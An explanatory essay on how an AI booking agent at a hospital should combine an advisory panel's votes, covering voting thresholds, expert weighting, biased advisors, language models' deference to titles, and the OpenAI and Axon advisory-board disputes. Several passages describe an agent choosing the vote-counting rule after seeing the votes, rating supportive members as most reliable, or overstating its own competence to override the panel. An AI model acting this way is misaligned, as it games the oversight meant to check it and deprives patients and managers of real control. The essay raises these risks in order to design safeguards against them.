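| Rule | Result of the 6–3 vote | Who gains from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (five of nine) | Approved | The group with the most seats |
| Supermajority (seven of nine) | Not approved | People who prefer the present system |
| Veto for any member | Not approved | The member who is hardest to satisfy |
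| Veto for affected members | Not approved | Patients who would get worse slots |
| Full split, no verdict | No verdict | Whoever interprets the vote |

A simple majority suits decisions that are easy to reverse, where a wrong approval does about as much harm as a wrong refusal. A three-month trial in one clinic might qualify. But the minority may include everyone who would bear the burden, as it does here.

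A supermajority makes sense when a wrong approval would be worse than a wrong rejection. Suppose again that each member independently approves a good policy 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time.

| Approvals needed | Good policy passes | Bad policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 90% | 10% |
| Six | 73% | 2.5% |
| Seven | 46% | 0.4% |
| Nine | 4% | 0.002% |

If good and bad policies are equally common, requiring six approvals is better than requiring five when a wrong approval is more than 2.3 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Requiring seven is better still only when a wrong approval is at least about 13 times as bad. The hospital can't calculate that ratio exactly, but managers and patients could discuss whether it is closer to two or to 20.

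Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this approach on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which had to accept or reject items such as factual claims and computer programs. Setting the required number of approvals according to how serious each kind of mistake was, and allowing for shared errors, reduced losses from mistakes by about 16% compared with majority voting. More than four fifths of that gain came from considering the seriousness of the mistakes. They also show that shared errors weaken the protection of a strict rule, because if all nine members of a committee always make the same mistakes, requiring nine approvals protects no better than requiring one.

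Giving every member a veto would stop almost every policy, including 96% of the good ones in the example. A veto suits a narrow set of objections that one person may be uniquely placed to raise, such as the nurse's warning that a particular delay could kill someone. Even then, the veto could just pause the policy until somebody checks the warning. Vetoes and supermajorities also favour the present system, though nobody asked the panel to approve it. If the policy failed, some patients would continue to wait longer because others waste popular slots.

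Reserving the veto for affected members is easier to defend when a policy burdens a few people for the benefit of many, but giving each of those members a separate veto is still risky. If each of the three members from the burdened group had an independent 30% chance of refusing a given policy, at least one would refuse it 66% of the time, but two or more would do so only 22% of the time. Requiring two of the three would prevent one person's unusual view from deciding the matter. The veto should cover only the burden on their group, since missing appointments doesn't give them expertise in the hospital's budget. Patients who would gain from the policy may fairly object that they are affected too and have no veto, but a veto would deny them a possible improvement, while the policy would leave the burdened group worse off than they are now.

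Reporting the full split without a verdict suits a panel that only advises, especially when its members disagree about values. It keeps the most information and doesn't present a 5–4 vote as agreement. But it lets the agent or the managers read 6–3 as "strong support" or as "serious division", whichever is more convenient. A panel with the power to approve or refuse has to give a verdict, but it can publish the split as well.

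### Fixing the rule in advance

Anyone who sees the votes before choosing the rule for combining them can often choose the verdict. With the English committees' votes, the choice of rule changed the outcome for five of the 18 applications. Every rule has a respectable argument for it, so the choice wouldn't look dishonest. A manager who wanted the booking policy could defend majority rule, and one who didn't could point out that the three people with most to lose had refused. An AI agent could instantly work out the result under every rule and write a persuasive case for the one that let it finish its task.

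If the agent can predict the panel's answers, it could choose a rule that gives the result it wants, even before the vote. The patients' organisation that appoints the panel should therefore set the rule for a whole class of cases before it knows the first one. It could change the rule later, but only for cases that the panel hasn't yet received.

The rule should also specify whether an absent member counts as a refusal, what happens in a tie, whether "approve with changes" counts as approval, and how the panel compares more than two options. Baum describes a problem that Condorcet also discovered, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose the panel is considering the new policy, reminders with help for transport, and the present system, and splits into three groups of three.

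| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three members | New policy | Reminders | Present system |
| Next three members | Reminders | Present system | New policy |
| Last three members | Present system | New policy | Reminders |

The new policy beats reminders by six votes to three, reminders beat the present system by six to three, and the present system beats the new policy by six to three. If the panel compares two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result. The panel could avoid this by voting yes or no on each option and choosing the one with the most approvals, with a tie-break agreed in advance.

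For policies like this one, a reasonable rule would require six approvals out of nine and let any two of the three members from the burdened group send the policy back once. The hospital would receive the verdict, the full split, and the votes on each condition. Under that rule, the 6–3 vote gives the policy just enough approvals, but the two patients and the relative can still return it to the agent with their objections.

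## Giving some advisors more weight than others

In the 6–3 vote on the booking policy, the clinic nurse's approval counted as much as the refusal of a patient who had missed appointments. One of them may judge such policies better, or have a stronger claim to be heard. The hospital could account for this by weighting the members, so that some answers count more than others, but it would be hard to find weights it could defend.

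### The best weights when accuracy is known

Suppose that several advisors answer a yes-or-no question independently, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each advisor has a known chance, p, of being right. Nitzan and Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman found that the most accurate rule is then a weighted vote, in which each advisor's weight is

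ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction is the odds that the advisor is right, and ln is the natural logarithm. An advisor who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of 2.20, while one who is right half the time has a weight of zero. An advisor who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as a "no".

If five advisors have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the first has a weight of 2.20, the second 0.85, and the other three about 0.41 each. The last four weights add up to 2.06, so the first advisor outvotes the other four combined, and the panel is right 90% of the time. A simple majority of the same five would be right 82% of the time.

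If the first advisor's true accuracy is 0.88, though, that advisor's weight falls to 1.99, and the other four should win when they all disagree with the first. In practice, nobody could reliably tell 0.90 from 0.88, since even a 100-question test has a margin of error of about six points.

That mistake hardly matters, because a hospital that always followed the 0.88 advisor would be right 88.0% of the time, and the ideal weights would raise this only to 88.1%. A large mistake matters much more. If the advisor believed to be best is actually right 60% of the time, a hospital that always follows that person will do worse than one that follows a simple majority, which would be right 72% of the time.

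Short tests make large errors in estimated accuracy likely. An advisor who answers all ten questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight, and therefore decides everything from then on. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that the original result doesn't address estimated accuracies. One simple precaution is to add an imaginary right answer and an imaginary wrong answer to every advisor's record. Ten out of ten then becomes 11 out of 12, which gives a weight of 2.40.

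Weights also make no difference when advisors are similar enough. If all five had accuracies between 0.64 and 0.70, any three would outweigh the other two, so the weighted vote would always match the simple majority. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the exact conditions for this. When skill varies more, the best member may deserve most of the weight, but the hospital would have to know who that is. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) found that, under some assumptions about how skill is distributed, following the best member is far more likely to be the ideal rule than following the majority.

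### Scoring advisors on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's Classical Model uses a test to estimate how reliable experts are. Organisations have used it for questions about nuclear safety, volcanoes and food poisoning. Before giving their real estimates, experts answer "seed" questions whose answers the organiser knows but they don't. The hospital might ask how many appointments patients missed at the eye clinic last year.

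For each question, the expert gives three figures: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below the low figure about once and above the high figure about once. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the formula for turning these counts into a calibration score. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. The table applies the formula to three invented experts.

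| Expert | Truth below the low figure | Between low and middle | Between middle and high | Above the high figure | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Slightly overconfident | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Very overconfident | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

The method calculates each expert's weight by multiplying this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, because anyone can be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges. In the usual version, experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Even without a cut-off, the second expert would count about a hundred times as much as the third if their ranges were equally narrow.

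The method has a good record on factual questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies with 530 experts. The researchers calculated weights from about 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49. The researchers also shuffled answers randomly among each panel's members, and found that experts on the real panels differed more in skill than luck could explain.

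In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, and the experts' middle estimates averaged 533. According to Cooke's article in the magazine Resources, combining their full ranges with equal weights gave an estimate of 286, with a 90% range of 1 to 4,769. Weighting the experts by their performance gave 230, with a range of 60 to 350, which would be far more useful to someone planning inspections.

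Critics mostly object that the weights depend too much on a few questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who argue that ten seed questions are too few and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Related questions make the problem worse. If a flu outbreak raised absences in every clinic, a nurse who had predicted absences at each one would get many answers wrong because of one event. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test that only 5% should fail.

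Calleo also simulated the effect on forecasts. With the usual cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two of the eight experts, and the forecasts were little or no better than with equal weights. Without a cut-off, the weighted forecasts clearly beat equal weights. This supports adjusting people's influence based on their performance, but suggests that the top scorer shouldn't decide alone.

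The booking panel could use Cooke's method to combine its absence estimates. Members who expect the policy to cause more absences already give a lowest and highest plausible figure, and the hospital could apply performance weights to those figures. It shouldn't use the same weights for the verdict, because a clerk's skill at estimating absence rates isn't evidence that the clerk can judge whether it is fair to make sick people wait longer. The hospital also can't write seed questions about fairness unless somebody already knows the answers. Moral questions that everyone agrees on wouldn't help set the weights, because nearly all the members would get them right.

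### Judging advisors by how often they agree

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how accurate people are when several of them, such as doctors, have judged the same cases and nobody knows the right answers. A computer starts by treating the majority answer to each case as correct and estimates each person's accuracy against those answers. It then recounts the votes, giving more weight to the people who seem more accurate. This may change some of the answers, so the computer repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The full method estimates each person's error rates separately for each type of case, so it can tell a strict judge from a careless one.

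This works well when most people are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, as in labelling photographs. On the booking panel, it could silence the people with the most to lose.

Suppose the nine members have voted on 20 earlier policies. The three from the burdened group objected together to eight of them and were outvoted each time. Each of the other six sided with the majority in 19 of the 20 votes. The first round of the calculation would give those six an accuracy of 0.95 and a weight of 2.94. The three objectors would have an accuracy of 0.60 and a weight of 0.41, so each would count about a seventh as much as each of the other six. The objectors may have been right about all eight policies, perhaps because they alone knew what the changes would do to a patient who relies on a carer. The calculation uses only the votes, so it would give them the same low weights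 even if they were right, and their next objection would be even easier to outvote.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains what is wrong with counting advisors in this way. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence, however reliable the guru is. A second advisor's agreement is evidence only if that advisor is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. An ethicist who agrees with the chair 80% of the time, whether the chair is right or wrong, adds no evidence by agreeing. Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another.

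### Goldman's five tests

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests, and track records. An AI system can use all five to some extent, but the easiest to apply are not the most informative.

A novice usually can't judge experts' arguments directly, because they depend on technical claims. Goldman suggests watching the experts debate instead. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more, though a quick and polished reply may show only practice at debating. An advanced AI has an advantage over a novice because it can often check the technical claims itself, but it may also find arguments for its own plan more convincing than they are. Judging advisors by their rebuttals would also undervalue a patient who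 writes two plain sentences, even if both were true and decisive.

An AI can easily count how many other experts agree. It can also check whether they reached their views independently, which a busy person rarely has time to do.

Credentials are easy to check but less useful than they look. Goldman treats a degree as another form of agreement, because established experts award it to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. Cooke reports that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status. Credentials also don't cover some practical knowledge, such as which buses run after an evening clinic.

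An advisor's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI could search for similar ties quickly. It would have to consider, though, that the patients are on the panel partly because they have an interest in the result.

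Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice can't predict a solar eclipse but can see whether an astronomer's prediction comes true. If the nurse predicts that absences will rise by a tenth in three months, the agent can wait and count them. It can keep such records for every advisor indefinitely. Verdicts about fairness can't be checked this way, so the test covers only the advisors' factual predictions.

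### What a biased advisor's answer is worth

The hospital doesn't have to ignore advisors who lean one way. It can allow for the lean, and the result is sometimes surprising. Suppose that a friendly board approves 95% of acceptable proposals and 60% of unacceptable ones. If a proposal is equally likely to be either, the board's approval raises the chance that it is acceptable only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%

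The board refuses 5% of acceptable proposals and 40% of unacceptable ones, so after a refusal the chance that the proposal is unacceptable is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 89%

Approval from this board is weak evidence, but refusal is strong evidence. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) makes the general point that an unexpected recommendation from a biased advisor can give a warning that a neutral advisor can't.

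This idea comes from Calvert, who showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker may benefit from consulting people who share their leaning. The table illustrates why by comparing the friendly board with a neutral advisor who is right 70% of the time, first for a hospital with an open mind and then for one that is already 80% sure its policy is acceptable.

| Chance that the policy is acceptable | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
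|---|---|---|
| Neutral advisor approves | 70% | 90% |
| Neutral advisor refuses | 30% | 63% |
| Friendly board approves | 61% | 86% |
| Friendly board refuses | 11% | 33% |

If the confident hospital acts on whatever seems more likely than not, it will go ahead even if the neutral advisor refuses, so that advisor's answer is useless to it. Only a refusal from the friendly board would stop it. The hospital therefore has good reason to listen when the booking clerk objects to the policy, since the clerk's managers want it. By the same logic, approval from a patient who would get a worse slot is better evidence than a refusal from that patient.

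An advisor who leans one way therefore needs two weights, one for approvals and one for refusals. For the friendly board, an approval has a weight of ln(0.95/0.60), or 0.46, and a refusal has a weight of ln(0.40/0.05), or 2.08, so one refusal outweighs four approvals. Suppose all nine members of the hospital's panel leaned this way and judged independently, and the policy started with even odds of being acceptable. A 6–3 vote in favour would leave only a 3% chance that it was acceptable, while an 8–1 vote would leave an 83% chance. Real members share many of their errors, so the true figures would be less extreme.

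The hospital would also have to know how often its advisors approve bad policies, which requires cases whose right answer isn't in dispute. Approval rates can change once advisors know how the hospital will use their answers. For example, a clerk whose refusal counts more than four times as much as an approval might hesitate to refuse. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models advisors who have their own aims and may stop reporting truthfully. In this model, consulting a second advisor can make a better-informed one less honest, so the leader sometimes does better by dropping the more loyal of the two.

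Persuading other people may call for a different advisor. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) extends Calvert's model to a leader who needs parliament's consent. To learn whether a project is worthwhile, the leader should ask someone with a similar leaning, but asking someone closer to parliament's view helps to convince parliament. The managers may learn most from the clerk's objections, while other patients would probably be more convinced by the approval of someone who has missed appointments.

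Disclosing an advisor's bias does not correct it. *Biased advice* reports that disclosing a conflict of interest improves laypeople's decisions when they can also consult an unbiased advisor, but may worsen them when the conflicted advice was sound. Managers who learn that the clerk has a conflict could dismiss a good answer, so they should compare the clerk's answer with the outside statistician's.

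### Equal weights or extra weight for those affected

A big advantage of equal weights is that nobody has to estimate them. They also prevent the agent from getting its plan approved by declaring the members who like it the most reliable.

Weighting all advisors equally is still a choice, and it gives a member who skimmed the file as much influence as one who spent a weekend on it. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) compared equal weights with Cooke's weights on panels of language models that answered questions with known answers. Equal weights worked well when every model was strong but became fragile when unreliable models joined, whereas Cooke's weights could identify the unreliable models. A hospital that carefully chooses nine advisors should need less protection from unreliable members than a developer who accepts any volunteer.

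The case for giving affected members extra weight rests partly on what they know. Goldman notes feminist philosophers' argument that a field that excludes certain viewpoints may miss some relevant evidence or fail to see why it matters. This is a strong reason to include patients who have missed appointments, but a weaker reason to count their votes twice. Once a patient has told the panel that the last bus leaves before the late clinics end, the other eight members know it too and can change their votes.

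The other advisors can't take on the patient's burden in the same way. If the policy fails, she will wait longer for treatment and the ethicist won't. Many people would say that this alone entitles her to more influence, whether or not she judges the policy better. A sceptic can reply that, if the vote is meant to show whether the policy is acceptable, her refusal is weak evidence, because most people in her position would refuse. That reply is fair if she is there to judge the policy, but it misses the point if she is there to speak for the people who would bear the burden.

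No test can determine how much extra weight a burden deserves, and small changes in weight can change the outcome. Doubling the weight of each of the three members from the burdened group would turn the 6–3 vote into a 6–6 tie, and anything more would turn it into a refusal.

On balance, the hospital should give everyone one vote on the verdict and use performance weights only to combine factual estimates. The burdened group already has a third of the seats, and two of its three members can send the policy back. Extra weight would give the group another advantage for the same reason, and outsiders would find this one harder to see and criticise. The argument for extra weight would be much stronger if the panel had only one affected member.

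### How language models weigh human advice

An agent that reads nine answers may give some of them more weight even if its developer never told it to. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four small or older language models yes-or-no questions, including moral ones, and told them how friends, experts or other models had answered. These answers were invented and right half the time, so they carried no information. When told that nine experts had all given the wrong answer to a moral question, the models gave that answer 64% of the time, compared with 39% when it was attributed to nine other models.

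Not all of that 64% is deference, because the models got between 13% and 38% of the moral questions wrong without advice. The 25-point gap between the two labels is better evidence, since only the label differed. The word "friends" had about as much effect as "other LLMs".

In a second experiment, one person and one other model gave opposite answers. The four models seldom changed their answers. When they did on a moral question, they moved towards the person's answer 81% of the time if the person was an expert and 28% of the time if the person was a friend.

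Both rank and expertise affect how much an advisor sways a model. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested models on mathematics, law and medicine, with endorsements from people ranging from students to professors and senior doctors. Endorsements of wrong answers lowered accuracy by 2 to 36 percentage points, with larger drops when the endorser ranked higher. Models that reason at length before answering were susceptible too.

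Models can also give too much weight to disagreement itself. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the evidence justified when advice opposed its first answer, and 1.1 times as much when advice supported it.

These results may not hold for the strongest current models. Bajaj and Tiganj didn't test cases where two people disagreed, and their models saw only the answers, without reasons. Still, a booking agent with similar tendencies might treat the ethicist as an expert and the patient as a friend, whatever weights the hospital had agreed on.

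The hospital can avoid part of the problem by using a fixed formula, rather than the agent, to count the votes. The agent will still have to interpret the members' reasons when it revises the policy. Its developer could give it the same nine answers twice, swapping the ethicist's and the patient's titles the second time. If the revised policy changes to suit whoever has the ethicist's title, the agent is responding to the title more than to the reasons.

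## When the AI or its developer disagrees with the panel

If the panel rejects the booking policy but the managers still want it, or the agent still predicts that it would do more good than harm, somebody has to decide whose judgement to follow. OpenAI and Axon have each faced this problem when advisors objected to a product the company wanted to build.

### OpenAI's council and the erotic chatbot

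In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI described a well-being council that would advise it on products, research and policy. OpenAI would remain accountable for the choices, and it never promised to follow the council's advice.

The company introduced the council's eight members on 14 October 2025. Hours later its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, without warning OpenAI's staff first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Altman defended the change on grounds of freedom. He said OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the change to R-rated films, which are open to adults but restricted for children (Fortune, 2025). He also said that ChatGPT would still respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis.

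In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, by then called "adult mode", and all eight members objected. The Wall Street Journal first reported this in March, and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* summarises the story. The members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly get access to adult mode. One member cited people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, and said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

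The warning about minors rested partly on errors in OpenAI's age estimates. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour, and at one point its system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. Around 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so the error could have let in as many as 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

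Altman and the council were partly answering different questions. The council predicted harm, while Altman argued about who should decide for adults. Both could be right, because an adult may be entitled to a product that harms some of the adults who choose it. But that argument doesn't cover minors, so OpenAI needed a much better answer to the objection about age.

In early March the company postponed the launch to work on higher priorities. It told the Journal that it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time, according to Futurism. Later that month it put the feature on hold indefinitely. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company wanted long-term research into sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment first. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de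 conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The council's warning about emotional attachment may have had some effect, but OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes engineers struggling to keep illegal scenarios out of the explicit material, employees who thought the feature didn't fit the company's mission, and investors who saw "relatively small upside". OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. Outsiders can't tell how much the council contributed, but its unanimous objection didn't stop the work by itself.

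Employees who oppose a product may have more to lose than council members do. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, lost her job soon after raising concerns about adult mode. TechRadar reports that OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to those concerns and cites a discrimination allegation against her, which she calls "absolutely false".

The council's membership has also changed. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names the original eight members, but OpenAI later listed only six. One of the two no longer listed, Sara Johansen, is now the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). She may well have more influence over products in that job than on the council, but she is no longer an outside critic.

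### Axon's board and the Taser drones

Axon's ethics board influenced the company's products for several years before most of its members resigned. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) says the board helped keep face recognition out of those products and helped get a tool for collecting social media data withdrawn.

The board spent more than a year considering drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against a small pilot in which police would have used a drone only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need.

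On 2 June, less than ten days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras. The board had never considered this use. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), its chair begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board, a step its operating principles required. Nine members resigned on 6 June, and Axon paused the project.

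Smith had said that the drones could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). That is a fair reason to publish an idea, but Axon could have consulted the 12 members of its ethics board first.

The members who resigned accepted that their role was advisory and that Axon had sometimes rejected their advice, but they objected to being bypassed while urging the company not to rush. That seems a reasonable standard for any panel without a veto: the developer may overrule the panel, but only after asking for its advice and listening to the answer. OpenAI did better than Axon in this respect because it briefed its council before launching anything, although Altman had announced the feature three months earlier.

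Resigning got a result within days, but a board can do it only once. Axon's next ethics council, set up that September, advises on a limited number of products a year, and an Axon executive vice-president leads it. The old board's reports disappeared from the company's website. By September 2023 Axon had bought a drone maker and was still exploring the idea of a Taser drone, though it had none for sale.

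A board's objection also doesn't bind other companies. In July 2026, schools in three American states were preparing to install drones meant to deter gunmen, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters*. Ryan Calo, one of the members who resigned from Axon's board, argues that the law must be the last safeguard.

### Whether a model is steadier than a board

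An AI system might also disagree with its panel. One argument for following the system is that ethics boards often split over the same case, whereas it might give the same answer every time.

*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by asking each for a yes or no answer to 60 short medical dilemmas, three times per dilemma. The most consistent models gave the same answer all three times in every case they answered, and the least consistent did so in 85% of cases.

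Different models agreed less often. On average, two models gave the same answer 79% of the time (kappa 0.55). All five models answered 59 of the cases, and their answers differed in 27 of those.

The three English committees had a kappa of 0.29, but the comparison with the models is loose because the committees read whole applications and could choose among several verdicts, while the models answered yes or no to scenarios of about 18 words. On the nine research ethics dilemmas, which are closest to a board's work, the models' kappa was only 0.18, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.41. Nine cases are too few to settle whether a group of models would agree more than a group of boards, but these results give no reason to think it would.

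A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Llama-3-8B, a small, old model, never changed its answer. It approved the proposed action in 17% of cases, while the other four models approved it in 39% to 44%. It disagreed with all four in 13 of the 19 cases that split four to one. If those questions have right answers, then either Llama or the other four models were wrong in each of the 13 cases, and we couldn't find out which by asking again. We can't find out from the study's results either, because the researchers deliberately set no correct answers.

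A smaller study makes the same distinction with facts. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each extract information from Japanese research documents ten times. Both models got the study design and the risks and benefits right every time. On the research aims and background, GPT-4o was fully accurate in eight runs and GPT-4 in three. The paper still rated both "highly reproducible" on that task because it counted any run that at least partly matched the document. One person did all the marking, and the task was to find information, not to judge whether a study was ethical.

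Models can also agree with one another and still disagree with people. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025), three models and five doctors answered 44 yes-or-no questions about patients' right to decide for themselves. Agreement was high among the doctors (a kappa of 0.77) and among the models (0.73). But each model matched the doctors' majority in only 22 to 27 of the 44 cases, where guessing would match about half. A hospital that only checked the models against one another would have missed their disagreement with the doctors.

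After the researchers reworked their prompts, the models matched the doctors in 38 to 40 cases. The researchers tuned the prompts on the same 44 cases, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl with a broken elbow to hospital. Gemini's first answer was that a surgeon could go ahead with a non-urgent operation. When the researchers changed the question to ask whether the surgeon had the necessary consent, Gemini answered no. The new wording supplied the ethical point missing from its first answer. The majority of doctors could also be wrong, though in this case it would be hard to argue against asking the parents.

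People often like the ethical advice that models give. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column, and compared his published answers with answers that GPT-4 wrote in a similar style. People who didn't know which was which chose GPT-4's advice as more useful 57% of the time. The academics and clergy who took part also leaned towards GPT-4, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

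In the main experiment, with 642 people, 72.6% of choices favoured a human expert when participants had seen only the dilemma. The share favouring Appiah's answer was 53.2% among participants who read both answers with labels and 46.3% among those who read them without labels. The first group said whom they would rather ask and the others said which answer was more useful, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The study measured how useful participants found the advice, not whether it was right. Similarly, if the booking agent wrote a reply to the panel's objections, the panel might find it persuasive whether or not the policy was fair.

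All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones would probably make far fewer mistakes in reading a protocol, but they still have no answer key for moral questions.

### Whose judgement should give way

The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at arithmetic, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has a good reason to prefer an answer just because it is their own, so they should both become much less confident. Philosophers call this the equal weight view. Critics reply, correctly, that a friend who added correctly has better evidence than one who made a mistake, but both friends feel as if they added correctly.

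Suppose that in the hospital, the agent and the panel are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the policy is as likely to be acceptable as not. If the agent approves the policy and the panel refuses it, the chance that it is acceptable is 50%, so the agent has no basis for going ahead.

If one side is more competent, its judgment should count for more. An agent that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, and a panel that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 in the agent's favour, so the panel's refusal lowers the probability that the agent is right from 90% to 69%.

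The weak point of this argument is the 90%, which nobody can measure for verdicts about fairness. A model's own estimate is a poor substitute. In the test by Mitsuyama and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro typically reported 95% confidence but changed its answer between runs in one case out of ten. An agent whose training had skewed its judgement could report being more competent than the panel, just as a sound agent would.

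Human managers tend to make a different mistake. In experiments published in 2004, the psychologist Ilan Yaniv found that people gave their own opinions more weight than an advisor's, and gave advice less weight the further it was from what they already thought. This is partly sensible, because extreme answers are more often wrong, but it also leads people to ignore the advice they could learn the most from. At least one language model has done the opposite and overreacted to advice that opposed its first answer. The hospital shouldn't rely on either the managers or the agent to judge case by case how much weight advice deserves.

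Another argument for deferring rests on the panel's authority rather than its accuracy. A footballer with a better view than the referee still has to leave the pitch when sent off. Similarly, if the hospital has given the panel the power to refuse, a refusal binds the agent even when it is mistaken, because the panel would have no power if its refusals applied only when the agent agreed. This argument doesn't apply to a panel that only advises, such as OpenAI's council, and it doesn't oblige the agent to carry out an unlawful instruction.

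For an AI system, I think authority is the strongest of these arguments, because the hospital can check who has the power to refuse but not who is better at ethics. The agent should still be free to argue its case openly. Sometimes the agent will be right, and patients will lose a good policy because it deferred.

### A panel that can stop but not permit

Under an asymmetric rule, the panel's objection could stop an action, but its approval couldn't permit one that was forbidden by law, by the developer's rules or by the agent's own judgement that it was wrong. For example, if the agent wanted to predict absences from patients' bank records, which the hospital had no right to see, nine approvals wouldn't allow it to use them.

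The table compares this rule with three others, assuming that the agent is right 90% of the time, the panel is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Good proposals that go ahead | Bad proposals that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the agent | 90% | 10% |
| Follow the panel | 80% | 20% |
| Act if either approves | 98% | 28% |
| Act only if both approve (the asymmetric rule) | 72% | 2% |

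The asymmetric rule blocks nearly all the bad proposals, but also more than a quarter of the good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each mistake is. Suppose that wrongly acting does nine times as much harm as wrongly waiting, and count each wrong wait as one unit of harm. Over 100 good and 100 bad proposals, the asymmetric rule stops 28 good ones and lets through two bad ones, for a total harm of 28 + 2 × 9, or 46. Following the agent gives 10 + 10 × 9, or 100. Following the panel gives 200, and acting if either approves gives 254.

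If both mistakes are equally bad, following the agent gives the lowest loss, at 20 compared with 30 for the asymmetric rule. The two rules do equally well when wrongly acting is 2.25 times as bad as wrongly waiting. The asymmetric rule therefore suits actions that could do serious harm, but requiring the panel's approval would be a nuisance for minor ones, such as changing the font on appointment letters.

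The rule also makes panel shopping less rewarding, because no number of approvals can authorize a forbidden action. But an agent could still look for a panel that doesn't object to an allowed action, so one panel's objection has to stand until somebody with authority lifts it.

The main objection to the rule is that waiting isn't always safe. Suppose the agent already sends reminders in six languages and the panel objects to five of them. Stopping those five would leave some patients with reminders they can't read. The hospital has to define the safe default for each kind of decision in advance, and sometimes the default will be to carry on. The rule also adds little protection if the panel believes whatever is in the agent's case file.

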